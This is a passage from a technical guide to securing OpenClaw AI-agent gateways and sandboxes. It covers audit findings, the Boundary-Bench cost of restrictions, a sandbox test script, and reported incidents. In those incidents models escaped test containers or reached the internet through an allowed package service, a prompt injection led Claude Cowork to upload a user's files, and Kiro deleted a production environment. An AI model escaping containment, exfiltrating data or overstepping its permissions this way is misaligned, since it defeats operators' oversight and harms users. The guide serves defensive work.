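A denylist entry can also look useful but match nothing. OpenClaw can send commands to nodes, which are other devices paired with the gateway, and `gateway.nodes.commands.deny` lists the commands they must refuse. It matches only exact OpenClaw command names, such as `system.run`, and ignores the shell text inside them, so an engineer who adds `rm -rf*` to stop deletions blocks nothing. The audit flags such entries, and the engineer can then deny `system.run` altogether or restrict it another way.

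Exceptions for individual agents are a third source. The engineer might set the `minimal` tool profile for all agents, then give one of them the `coding` profile for an afternoon's work. That agent keeps its shell and file tools until someone removes the exception. The audit reports this as a warning, `tools.profile_minimal_overridden`, because the exception may be deliberate.

A configuration can drift even if nobody edits it. OpenClaw's developers changed the default for where shell commands run to `auto`, so an operator who read the older documentation could misunderstand what an unedited configuration file does. The audit looks for configurations written on the assumption that commands still run in the sandbox. If the operator requires the sandbox for shell commands while it is off, OpenClaw refuses to run them, which makes that mistake easier to notice.

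A browser container keeps the options it started with, so correcting the configuration file may not change a container that is already running. The audit compares the labels on existing browser containers with the current configuration and warns the operator to recreate any that are out of date. It also warns when an agent can't use the "write" tool but still has a shell, which is the read-only trap described earlier.

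### An open chat group and a new proxy

Suppose the operations agent on the example server now has an unsandboxed shell for diagnosing faults, and only the engineer can message it. The gateway listens on loopback and requires a long random token. An audit reports no critical findings.

The engineer then makes two changes in one afternoon. The first opens Slack group chats so that colleagues can ask the agent for help. The second puts a sign-on proxy in front of the control panel, on the same server. The proxy checks each visitor's company login and passes the person's name to the gateway in a header. The relevant settings are now:

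```json5
{
  gateway: {
    bind: "loopback",
    trustedProxies: ["127.0.0.1"],
    auth: {
      mode: "trusted-proxy",
      trustedProxy: {
        userHeader: "x-company-user",
        allowLoopback: true,
      },
    },
  },
  channels: {
    slack: { groupPolicy: "open" },
  },
}
```

Going by OpenClaw's list of checks, the next audit should report six new findings.

| Finding | Severity | Cause |
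|---|---|---|
| `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec` | Critical | People in shared chats can reach an agent that runs host commands without approval |
| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` | Critical or warning | No sandbox contains the agent's tools |
| `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | Warning | Several people appear to share a gateway designed for one operator |
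| `gateway.trusted_proxy_auth` | Critical | The gateway relies on the proxy to identify users |
| `gateway.trusted_proxy_allow_loopback` | Warning | The gateway accepts identities from a proxy on the same machine |
| `gateway.trusted_proxy_no_allowlist` | Warning | Anyone with a company login can use the control panel |

OpenClaw's documented order for fixing findings starts with open chats that can reach tools. The engineer first restricts who can send messages by changing `groupPolicy` to `allowlist`, which the `--fix` option can do, and naming the right channel. The engineer then removes the agent's shell access and leaves it the narrow `services` tools described earlier, which are enough for colleagues who need a website restarted. These changes should clear the first two findings. The warning about several users may remain, which is correct because colleagues still share one agent.

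Network exposure comes next. The critical finding about the proxy would remain even with a perfect configuration, because it concerns the login mode itself. The loopback warning deserves more attention than its severity suggests, because any program on the server can connect directly to the gateway and put the engineer's name in the header. If the coding agent installs a malicious package, the package can take control of the gateway this way.

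Colleagues can already make requests by chat, so only the engineer needs the control panel. The simplest fix is to restore the token and the nginx settings given earlier, or to use an SSH tunnel with no proxy. The gateway also needs its own account, or the malicious package could read the token from the configuration file. The afternoon's changes didn't affect remote browser control, file permissions or plugins, which the later steps in OpenClaw's order cover.

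OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* adds tests that the engineer needs to run even after reading the settings. After a deep audit, they should check that an authorised person can connect, that an unauthorised one can't, and that messages reach only the intended agent. They should also write down which warnings they have accepted. The engineer made two exposure changes at once, although the runbook advises understanding the current change before starting another.

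If the gateway may already have been open to strangers, the runbook recommends returning it to loopback, disabling direct messages and blocking shell commands. The operator then closes the public route, replaces the gateway's tokens and any other affected credentials, and reviews the logs. A clean audit at that point would show that the settings have improved, but not what anyone did before they were fixed.

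### When to run an audit

When an audit follows a change, any mistake stays live until the audit runs. If the engineer audits every 24 hours and a mistake is equally likely at any time, it goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. Fogel and Cohen's decoy gateway received its first probes within minutes, so a daily audit is a poor way to catch a public gateway. The important check is the one the engineer runs before opening the gateway to the public.

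A reasonable schedule for the example server would be:

| When | What to run | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening a chat or network route | Deep audit, plus a test from outside | Find mistakes before strangers can use them |
| After any settings change | Plain audit, or a deep one if the change affects exposure | Find unintended effects |
| After updating OpenClaw or a plugin | Deep audit | Find changed defaults and apply any new checks |
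| Every day | Plain audit, compared with the previous result | Find edits nobody reported |

For the comparison, the engineer can save the severity and identifier of every finding:

```bash
openclaw security audit --json \
  | jq -r '.findings[] | .severity + " " + .checkId' \
  | sort > audit-new.txt
diff audit-old.txt audit-new.txt
```

`jq` extracts fields from the JSON report, and `diff` compares the result with a saved list from the previous run. Lines starting with `>` are new, and those starting with `<` were removed. In the example above, the engineer would see six lines starting with `>`. The list needs to include severity because a finding keeps the same identifier when it rises from a warning to critical.

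This short list can miss a change in a finding's details, such as a second agent having a problem that one agent already had, so the engineer should also keep the full JSON report.

### Checking against the operator's own rules

A list of general mistakes doesn't include a company's own requirements. OpenClaw comes with an optional Policy plugin that compares the configuration with rules the operator writes, such as "Telegram must not be enabled". According to OpenClaw's *Policy*, the plugin reports drift but, unlike a tool policy, doesn't block tool calls.

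The rules for the example server might include:

```json5
{
  gateway: {
    exposure: { allowNonLoopbackBind: false },
  },
  tools: {
    elevated: { allow: false },
  },
}
```

Each check also produces a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when its input changes. According to OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state*, the fingerprint covers the rules, the observed settings, the findings and whether the result was clean. It leaves out the time of the check, so an unchanged server gives the same fingerprint every day. The engineer reviews a clean result once and records its fingerprint. The command `openclaw policy watch` then repeats the check, every two seconds by default, and reports any mismatch.

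The fingerprint can reveal changes that break no rule, such as a newly connected MCP server. But intended changes also alter it, so somebody has to review and accept each one. People who approve permission prompts by habit may accept new fingerprints the same way.

An organisation with many gateways can also compare each team's rules with a central baseline. OpenClaw's *Run and configure policy checks* says a team may shorten an allowlist or lengthen a denylist, but not the reverse. This rule resembles Progent's test for policy updates.

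Lobster's *Policy Conformance*, a guide to one person's OpenClaw installation, describes a daily run of 52 checks that alerts the owner if any setting has drifted. The rules list exactly which extra tools each restricted agent has, so even a harmless-looking addition produces a finding. The owner still keeps a separate script, because the plugin doesn't read saved command approvals, the gateway's log or scheduled jobs.

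A clean policy result also means little without the number of checks run. The plugin checks only what the operator has written rules for, so with an empty policy file it runs no checks and reports no findings.

### What a clean audit can miss

OpenClaw's audit examines only OpenClaw, so it may find nothing wrong even if the separate `services` program on the example server accepts connections from the internet without a login. The published list of checks, which isn't exhaustive, includes one for browser containers that publish a port beyond loopback but none for the gateway container's port. A scan of the server's public address would find both kinds of exposure.

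Live probes can also fail, and Huang (2026) warns in *OpenClaw Threat Model* that an operator may trust a deep audit that never reached the gateway. OpenClaw now reports this failure as `gateway.probe_failed`, but only as a warning, so a script that looks only for critical findings would miss it. Huang recommends a separate check for important installations.

The audit also depends on the machine it runs on. OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who can edit the gateway's settings as a trusted operator. On the example server, that includes any malicious program running as `dev`, which could loosen a setting after the audit or replace the audit command with one that always reports success. Saving results on another machine would preserve a record of earlier runs but wouldn't make a report from a compromised host reliable.

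Operators can silence findings too. A suppression names an identifier and can be limited to findings whose title or details contain certain words:

```json5
{
  security: {
    audit: {
      suppressions: [
        {
          checkId: "plugins.tools_reachable_permissive_policy",
          detailIncludes: "backup-plugin",
          reason: "The engineer wrote this plugin",
        },
      ],
    },
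  },
}
```

It is reasonable to allow this, because a company that deliberately uses a sign-on proxy would otherwise see the same critical finding every day, and staff might stop reading the report. But a broad suppression can hide a later problem with the same identifier. For example, the rule above would cover every plugin if the engineer left out `detailIncludes`.

OpenClaw limits this in two ways. The JSON report moves suppressed findings to a separate `suppressedFindings` list instead of deleting them, and an information-level notice that can't be suppressed shows when suppressions are active. Scripts that compare runs should read both the list and the notice.

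An agent may also be able to add a suppression. When an agent edits this setting through the shell, OpenClaw applies its ordinary command-approval rules, which by default require no approval on the host. A prompt injection could therefore lead an unsandboxed agent to weaken the gateway and hide the resulting finding. The main sign left in the report would be the notice that suppressions are active, and an engineer who had already added a suppression would be used to seeing that notice.

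### Flaws that correct settings don't fix

Good settings can't make up for every flaw in the software that applies them. In February 2026, Oasis Security disclosed ClawJacked, a way for a website to take over a gateway that listened only on loopback and required a password. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes how code on a malicious page could connect to the gateway through the browser of a developer who opened the page. The code could guess passwords without limit because the gateway didn't slow down local attempts. After a correct guess, the gateway automatically approved the code as a trusted device.

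A long random password would have made the guessing impractical, and the current audit warns about short ones. But the code itself lacked a limit on guesses. OpenClaw's developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of Oasis's report.

Four OpenClaw flaws that Cyera reported, fixed in version 2026.4.22, show the same problem with sandboxes, since an audit could have confirmed that the sandbox was on without finding any of them. According to The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026), two of them let code in an OpenShell sandbox read or write files outside its permitted directory. Another let a program on the same machine claim to be the gateway's owner by setting a flag that OpenClaw didn't verify.

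Another flaw let agents cause configuration drift themselves through the `gateway` tool mentioned earlier. A denylist was supposed to stop the tool from changing sensitive settings, but the developers maintained it by hand, and it fell behind as they added new settings, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. A misled model could change settings for command execution, network proxies and credential forwarding, and the changes survived a restart.

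Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist, so the tool now rejects changes to any setting the developers haven't permitted. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. If the developers add a setting and forget to classify it, the agent can't change it.

Updating to that version stops new changes of this kind but doesn't necessarily reverse old ones. An audit after the update can find altered settings that match a listed mistake, and comparing the file with a trusted copy would find the rest.

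Finding flaws in the code requires a code review. Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that pairs security engineers and AI models with open-source projects. OpenClaw's developers called the review a "security audit" when they announced the result, so it is easily confused with the command of the same name.

The reviewers confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the developers' account published in September. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The developers fixed all that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

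The review repeatedly found cases where permissions didn't carry over between the steps of an agent's request, or where OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another. It also showed that OpenClaw needs to recheck permissions during long tasks, a requirement of complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Without those checks, the engineer could remove a colleague from an allowlist and get a clean audit while a task the colleague had started continued with the old access.

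Human review also matters because AI tools produce many false reports. OpenClaw's maintainers received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026 and closed 746 as invalid. Engineers in the Patch the Planet programme check the findings before maintainers see them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

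### Audits, safer defaults and outside scans

OpenClaw's security documentation describes its defaults as conservative and the audit as the way to check whether an installation has drifted from them. This approach is sensible if the defaults are good and operators run the audit. But it doesn't help operators who have never heard of the audit, and they may be the most likely to have an exposed gateway.

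Safer defaults protect those operators too. The gateway requires a login before it listens beyond loopback, and it now rejects blank tokens and passwords at startup. OpenClaw's audit still checks for a missing login and a blank password, but a running gateway should rarely have either. The operator learns of the problem at once because the gateway doesn't start, whereas an audit finding can go unnoticed until somebody looks.

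Defaults can't replace audits in every case. OpenClaw can refuse to run a public gateway with a blank password, because no sensible operator wants one. But a company may want an open chat group for an agent that only answers questions, so refusing all open groups would block legitimate uses. A warning that depends on which tools the agent has fits better.

The sandbox is still off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register, lists that default among the product's continuing risks, along with a new local store that keeps credentials unencrypted on disk. The audit mostly accepts the default. It reports a disabled sandbox only when other settings make that dangerous or misleading, so an operator can pass the audit without turning the sandbox on.

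The engineer can also check the setup with outside tools. SecureClaw, an open-source add-on for OpenClaw, runs 55 checks, according to SecurityWeek. It also includes a skill that teaches the agent to recognise attacks, but the skill depends on the model following instructions. An internet scan tests what an attacker could reach from outside the server and can find a port that Docker published by accident. It can't check file permissions or who may message the agent in Slack, so the engineer needs both internet scans and configuration audits.

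It is still uncertain how much audits reduce exposure, and OpenClaw's pages on the audit command give no figures. Censys's count of reachable control panels rose during 2026. The command was available for most or all of that time, but OpenClaw also gained many users, so the rise doesn't show whether audits reduce exposure. A fair test would assign some operators to run scheduled audits and others to continue as before, then scan both groups' gateways from outside to see which ones strangers could still open.

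## Summer 2026: what sandbox restrictions cost and how to test that they hold

A configuration audit can confirm that the coding agent's sandbox is on, but not how much work the agent can still finish inside it. This also matters for security, because an engineer whose tasks keep failing may turn the sandbox off. In August 2026, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how restrictions affect the work agents can finish. Their paper, *Permission Denied*, uses Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to an existing test of coding agents.

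### Twelve agents under three policies

The existing test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out from the command line, such as building a compiler, recovering lost work in Git or setting up a web server. A program called a verifier checks each result.

The researchers tested 12 pairs of a model and a harness, the agent software that runs the model. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four in a harness called Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, which makes 9,612 attempts:

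- **Control** gives the agent administrator (root) rights, an open network and write access everywhere.
- **Non-root** runs the agent under an ordinary account that can't regain root rights. The network and files stay open.
- **NIST-derived high** restricts the network, files and privileges together. It takes its name from a US government catalogue of security controls.

Under the strictest policy, a proxy allows connections to 205 domains, mostly code hosts, package registries and cloud services. The researchers adapted this allowlist from the default for Claude Code's web version and didn't tailor it to the tasks. The tasks' official solutions use 30 domains, 21 of which are not on the list.

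System directories and most of the home directory are read-only, while the project, temporary files and caches stay writable. The agent can't use `sudo` or gain privileges by starting another program. It can still read files anywhere, so on the example server this policy would not hide the SSH key.

Nobody told the agents about these limits. They saw only ordinary errors, such as a refused connection or a message that the file system was read-only.

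### Fewer solved tasks and larger bills

Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and running costs rose by 16% to 167% across all 12 pairs. The table shows five of the pairs, with the average cost of one run through all 89 tasks.

| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
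| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 63.3% | $123.44 | $164.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. Luna had the smallest rise in cost and one of the largest drops in success rate. A ranking from an unrestricted benchmark can therefore mislead a company that restricts its agents. Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 5 by 1.5 points without restrictions and by 8.2 points under the strictest policy. Three attempts per task are enough to show that the pairs respond differently, but too few to settle small differences.

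Success rates also depend on the harness. When the researchers moved Luna from Codex to Grok Build, its success rate without restrictions fell from 71.9% to 34.5%. The results therefore apply to particular pairs of model and harness, and an engineer who uses the same model in different software may find that restrictions lower its success rate by a different amount.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks are impossible under the strictest policy. Six require changes to directories that the policy makes read-only. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and is not on the allowlist. The researchers showed that the other 82 tasks can be solved under the policy. The next table gives the outcomes for those tasks across all 12 pairs.

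| Outcome | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up when a limit got in their way. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. A wrong solution may be worse for the engineer than a timeout, because the agent hands over work that looks finished.

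Removing root rights lowered success by 5.6 points, three quarters of the total loss, and the remaining restrictions lowered it by another 1.8. The coding agent on the example server already runs under `dev`, an ordinary account, so adding a sandbox may lower its success by less than the headline figures suggest. The agent could still cost more to run, as Grok 4.5's bill rose from $81.59 to $123.49 between the second policy and the third.

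To find the source of the extra cost, the researchers ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. With them, the success rate stayed at about 84% on building a compiler but fell from 90% to 29% on training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. In nearly all the restricted runs, the agent gave up on a blocked approach and built a replacement, for example by compiling its tools from source.

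Enforcement itself probably adds little overhead. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp, reports that Landlock's network rules add no overhead to each system call. In one of its tests, the slowdown from seccomp was too small to measure.

The Boundary-Bench study measures only how much restrictions hinder agents, not how much security they provide. It included no attacks on the agents, so the results don't show whether the strictest policy would stop more thefts or deletions than the others. All the results also come from one benchmark, and many of its tasks involve installing system software, which an agent working on an established project may rarely need to do.

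In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller test with one model. In a sandbox without a network connection, the agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. The runs it did not complete were exactly those that had to upload something.

### Predicting the losses before deployment

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, a series of commands known to work. The researchers ran all 89 reference solutions under the strictest policy, without an agent. Fifty still worked. For another 32 tasks, the reference solution failed but the researchers found a different one that obeyed the policy, and the remaining seven were the impossible tasks.

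This check predicted most of the agents' losses. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that could be chance. On the 32 tasks where it broke, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose to 2.59 times its original level. Those 32 tasks accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. The two groups had similar success rates without restrictions, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

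A likely reason is that agents first try to install a missing tool the usual way, with the system's package manager, which needs root rights. If the sandbox blocks that, the agent has to find another way, such as unpacking the tool inside the project, and each extra step takes time and can go wrong.

An operator can run the same check before deploying an agent. The example company doesn't have official reference solutions, but it has scripts that install, build and test its software. The engineer can:

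1. run each script in the planned sandbox, without an agent;
2. expect only small losses on work whose scripts still pass;
3. trace each failure to the limit that caused it;
4. provide a permitted alternative, such as a preinstalled library or a writable cache;
5. change the rule, or keep that work away from the agent, if no alternative exists.

The earlier `npm install` command might fail at step 1 because it can't write to its cache. Giving it a writable cache for that project is safer than approving a run outside the sandbox each time.

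The company's own tests may also need correcting. In one benchmark task, the agent had to build the database program SQLite. Under the strictest policy, no attempt passed the original verifier, which looked for the program only where a root user would find it. After the researchers changed the verifier to accept a copy in the project directory, 80.6% of the attempts passed.

Logs of blocked actions can show which rules cause trouble, but the raw counts are misleading. About a third of attempts with complete records ran into at least one limit. Attempts that hit a network block had 10.5 refusals on average, because programs kept retrying the same address. Package installers often retry automatically, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is trying to escape. An engineer would learn more by counting the different addresses that the sandbox blocked.

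### Checks before every run

Before each attempt, Boundary-Bench checked that the restrictions were active. It tried forbidden actions directly and through workarounds, such as a nested shell or a child process, to check that they failed. It also tried permitted actions to check that they worked.

If a required check failed, the agent didn't start, and the researchers replaced the sandbox with a new one. Claude Code's sandbox lacks this fail-safe default. *Sandlock* describes similar checks, which its developers ran before measuring speed.

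The permitted actions matter because a broken sandbox can pass all the other checks. If the sandbox program crashes on startup, every forbidden action fails, and the engineer might conclude that the limits are working.

The checks also have to use the same configuration as the agent. *ParseGap* found that Codex's read-only sandbox held in every case when tested alone, but that matching rules for approved commands could switch it off. An engineer who tested the sandbox and the rules separately could miss this.

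Singh and Srinivasa warn that a control may log a request as blocked even though the data arrived by another route. They therefore checked the files left behind and the messages the receiving server got, rather than relying on the control's log.

### A scale for enforcement strength

A passed check shows that a limit worked once, but not how hard it is to get around. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open-source proposal from March 2026, rates that difficulty from 0 to 4. The table applies the scale to network limits.

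| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Commands can connect to any address |
| 1 | The program can ignore the limit | A setting tells programs to use a proxy, but they can connect directly |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, and an operator can change it | The system sends all traffic through a filtering proxy |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | The kernel refuses connections outside a fixed list |
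| 4 | The resource is absent | The sandbox has no network device |

The taxonomy scores seven parts of a sandbox separately: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. This is useful because a strong limit on one part can distract from a missing limit on another. According to its author, the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which gives a false sense of security.

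*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's scoring guide, counts the threat of data theft as addressed only when a sandbox scores at least 2 in each of three categories: files, network and credentials. Claude Code scores 3 for files and 3 for the network but 1 for credentials, so the guide counts the threat as only partly addressed. This matches the package installation described earlier, in which only the network rule protected a readable SSH key.

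An engineer who keeps a product's default settings may have less protection than its published score implies, because the guide scores what a product can enforce once configured. The guide lowers a score to 1 if the sandbox has an escape hatch, but Claude Code scores 3 even though it can offer to rerun a failed command outside its sandbox. That score is easier to justify with the option turned off.

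The method for combining products is also optimistic. It takes the higher of two products' scores for each part, which assumes that adding one control never weakens another. The Codex result in *ParseGap* is a counterexample, because adding approval rules disabled a sandbox that had worked without them.

The scale doesn't measure how much a limit permits, either. A kernel rule can score 3 even if the allowlist includes a site where anyone can upload files. The project separately scores how finely an operator can set the rules, but that score doesn't show whether a particular operator chose them well.

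The taxonomy is still under review, and its scores come mostly from documentation. A program called `ast-probe` can test a real sandbox from the inside and report scores, so it can also help detect drift. It can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox.

### A short test plan for the example server

The engineer wants the coding agent to be able to change the project and download packages, but not read the SSH key or connect anywhere else. The engineer runs the following script from the project directory to test those requirements, where `in_sandbox` stands for the command that starts the agent's sandbox.

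```bash
stop() { echo "Do not start the agent: $1" >&2; exit 1; }
key="$HOME/.ssh/id_ed25519"
probe="sandbox-probe-$$"
site="https://example.com"

# Outside the sandbox, both of these should work.
[ -r "$key" ] || stop "the test key is missing"
curl -sf -m 10 "$site" >/dev/null || stop "the test site is down"

# Forbidden actions should fail.
in_sandbox cat "$key" >/dev/null 2>&1 && stop "the SSH key is readable"
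in_sandbox sudo -n true 2>/dev/null && stop "sudo works"
in_sandbox curl -sf -m 10 "$site" >/dev/null 2>&1 \
  && stop "an unlisted site is reachable"
in_sandbox sh -c "curl -sf -m 10 --noproxy '*' $site" >/dev/null 2>&1 \
  && stop "a child process can bypass the proxy"
in_sandbox touch "$HOME/$probe" 2>/dev/null
rm "$HOME/$probe" 2>/dev/null && stop "the home directory is writable"

# Permitted actions should work.
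in_sandbox touch "$probe"
rm "$probe" || stop "the project is not writable"
in_sandbox curl -sf -m 10 https://registry.npmjs.org/ >/dev/null \
  || stop "the package registry is unreachable"
```

The first two tests run outside the sandbox because a missing key or a website that is down would make the later tests pass for the wrong reason. The script also looks for the test files from outside, because some sandboxes give a program a temporary home directory, where it can create a file without changing the real home directory.

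To test a built-in sandbox such as Claude Code's, the engineer should try the same actions through the agent's own shell tool, with the usual approval rules in place. Otherwise the test may miss the kind of interaction that *ParseGap* found.

The script takes seconds, so it can run before every session. Other tests are worth repeating less often:

| When | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| After changing a sandbox rule | Run the company's install, build and test scripts in the sandbox | They pass, or the engineer knows why not |
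| After changing the model, agent or tools | Ask each agent to do something its policy forbids | The software refuses, whatever the model tries |
| After changing the allowlist | Review what each allowed service can do | No service offers a way around another limit |
| Every few months | Trigger a harmless blocked connection without warning | Someone notices, stops the agent and can revoke its credentials |

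A score of at least 2 each for files, network and credentials would be a sensible minimum for this server. Hiding the home directory and keeping the cloud token out of the agent's environment would raise the credentials score above Claude Code's published score of 1.

### Every reachable service is part of the boundary

Three disclosures in 2026 showed how containment fails in practice. In March, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reported that models could reliably escape from test containers with common misconfigurations. In July, an OpenAI model under evaluation reached the internet through a package service that its sandbox was allowed to use, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*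 (2026) disclosed three incidents in which models had internet access that the company had not intended.

The OpenAI case is most relevant to anyone who writes an allowlist. A sandbox can block every direct route to the internet and still allow a connection to a service that has internet access. That service's permissions and flaws then partly determine what the agent can reach.

An allowed service can also let data out while working as designed. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, where hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The upload went through Anthropic's own domain, which the allowlist had to permit. Anthropic now considers an allowlist entry a "capability grant", because allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts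 only requests carrying the current session's token.

The engineer can go through the services that the coding agent might reach and limit what each can do.

| Service | What it could do for the agent | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Public package registry | Accept uploads from anyone with an account | Use an internal mirror that only allows downloads |
| Operations agent's gateway | Run that agent's tools | Block loopback connections from the sandbox, and hide the gateway's token |
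| `services` program | Remove the company's website | Require a login and reject requests from the coding agent |
| Docker's control socket | Start a container with access to the whole disk | Keep the socket out of the sandbox |

The mirror in the first row can also be a risk. It needs internet access to fetch packages, so a flaw in it could open the same kind of route that OpenAI's models found. The engineer should let it connect only to the registry, prevent agents from writing to it, and keep credentials for other systems off it. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its own research systems, which requires that a single compromised workload or service not be enough to give unauthorised internet access.

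### Bad sandboxes or better models?

Some commentators blame the sandboxes. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues that many sandboxes are easy to escape because their builders omitted ordinary protections, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome at OpenAI. He estimates that OpenAI's network limit would score 2 on the taxonomy's scale, although the company had not published enough to score most of the other parts. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* similarly recommends checking settings regularly instead of once.

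This explanation fits Anthropic's disclosure well. The company found that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet connection open, and that checking every connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. The explanation also fits the March tests, in which every successful escape relied on a known misconfiguration or a publicly disclosed flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

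OpenAI's case fits less well, because the company had tested and validated its sandbox and the models used previously unknown flaws. Giving the package service internet access was a weakness in the design, but the original tests hadn't exposed the danger.

Others argue that more capable models weaken any fixed boundary. Anthropic says such models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Marchand and colleagues at first recorded no escapes at their two hardest levels, but they revised the paper within two months because a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached the top of the public benchmark. The newer models also had 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, which may explain some of the improvement.

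The two explanations are compatible. A badly configured sandbox is a problem with any model, and a more capable model is more likely to find its faults. A sandbox that passed every test in spring may therefore give less protection against a newer model in autumn, even if its settings haven't changed, so the test plan includes a new round of tests whenever the model changes. Pillar Security's chief executive also recommends in SC Media retesting after changes to the model, tools or permissions.

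It also makes sense to remove access where possible instead of guarding it. If the SSH key isn't in the sandbox, a model that gets better at finding flaws still has to escape before it can read the key. A filtering proxy gives weaker assurance because it has to handle the agent's requests, any of which might exploit an unknown flaw.

Even a well-tested boundary can fail, and someone then has to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. As the TechRadar article points out, the taxonomy has no score for this. It covers whether logs exist but not how quickly a warning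 reaches a person. The example company could adopt a similar rule and let whoever receives the alert stop the agent without asking the engineer first.

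## 2026: rules for single actions and for credentials

A sandbox that passes every test in the engineer's plan still leaves two gaps. The coding agent can do harm inside the area it is allowed to use, for example by deleting the tests it should be fixing. The sandbox's limits also apply only on the example server. If the operations agent holds a valid credential for the company's cloud account, the cloud provider will carry out any request that credential permits, whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox.

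Controls that decide on one action at a time can narrow the first gap. The second needs limits on the credentials themselves.

### An outage with valid permissions

In December 2025, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, used the company's coding agent Kiro to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Kiro had operator-level permissions. It deleted the whole production environment to rebuild it, and Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in a Chinese region, according to @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選”* (2026), which summarises a blog post by Docker. AWS then required a second person to review production changes made by AI.

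Amazon blamed the access settings rather than the agent. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has a commercial reason to present the case as a warning about agents. Both accounts nevertheless support narrower permissions. Fixing a small bug doesn't require permission to delete a production environment, and without that permission Kiro's attempt would have failed with an error.

Kiro had to reach AWS to do its job, so the remote system was the best place to block the action, as it was when Replit's agent deleted a database. Peer review is a reasonable addition for production changes, which are rare enough that a reviewer can read each one. It suits the example company's operations agent less well, because a restart at three in the morning can't wait for a reviewer.

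### How AgentBouncer decides on a system call

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a control for harmful actions that fixed limits would miss. It checks system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, so it can monitor what a program does even if the command that started it looked harmless.

One of the test attacks uses a malicious tool called `validate_patch`. The tool checks the format of a code change, as its description promises, and then deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords in scrambled form. The agent's conversation shows only a sensible tool call and a sensible result. AgentBouncer handles the deletion in these steps:

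1. When the agent calls the tool, AgentBouncer records the user's task, the tool call and the explanation that the agent's model gave for it.
2. The tool asks the kernel to delete the file. A seccomp rule makes the kernel pause this call and pass it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the tool's container.
3. AgentBouncer checks whether it has already decided on the same request during this task.
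4. If not, it consults a list of fixed rules. The default list has 60 entries, all of which allow something common and harmless, such as running system programs.
5. If no rule applies, it checks whether an earlier decision covers a whole directory. For example, permission to write one temporary test file may extend to the folder that contains it.
6. If that fails too, AgentBouncer asks a language model, called the arbiter, whether the action is necessary for the task and safe.
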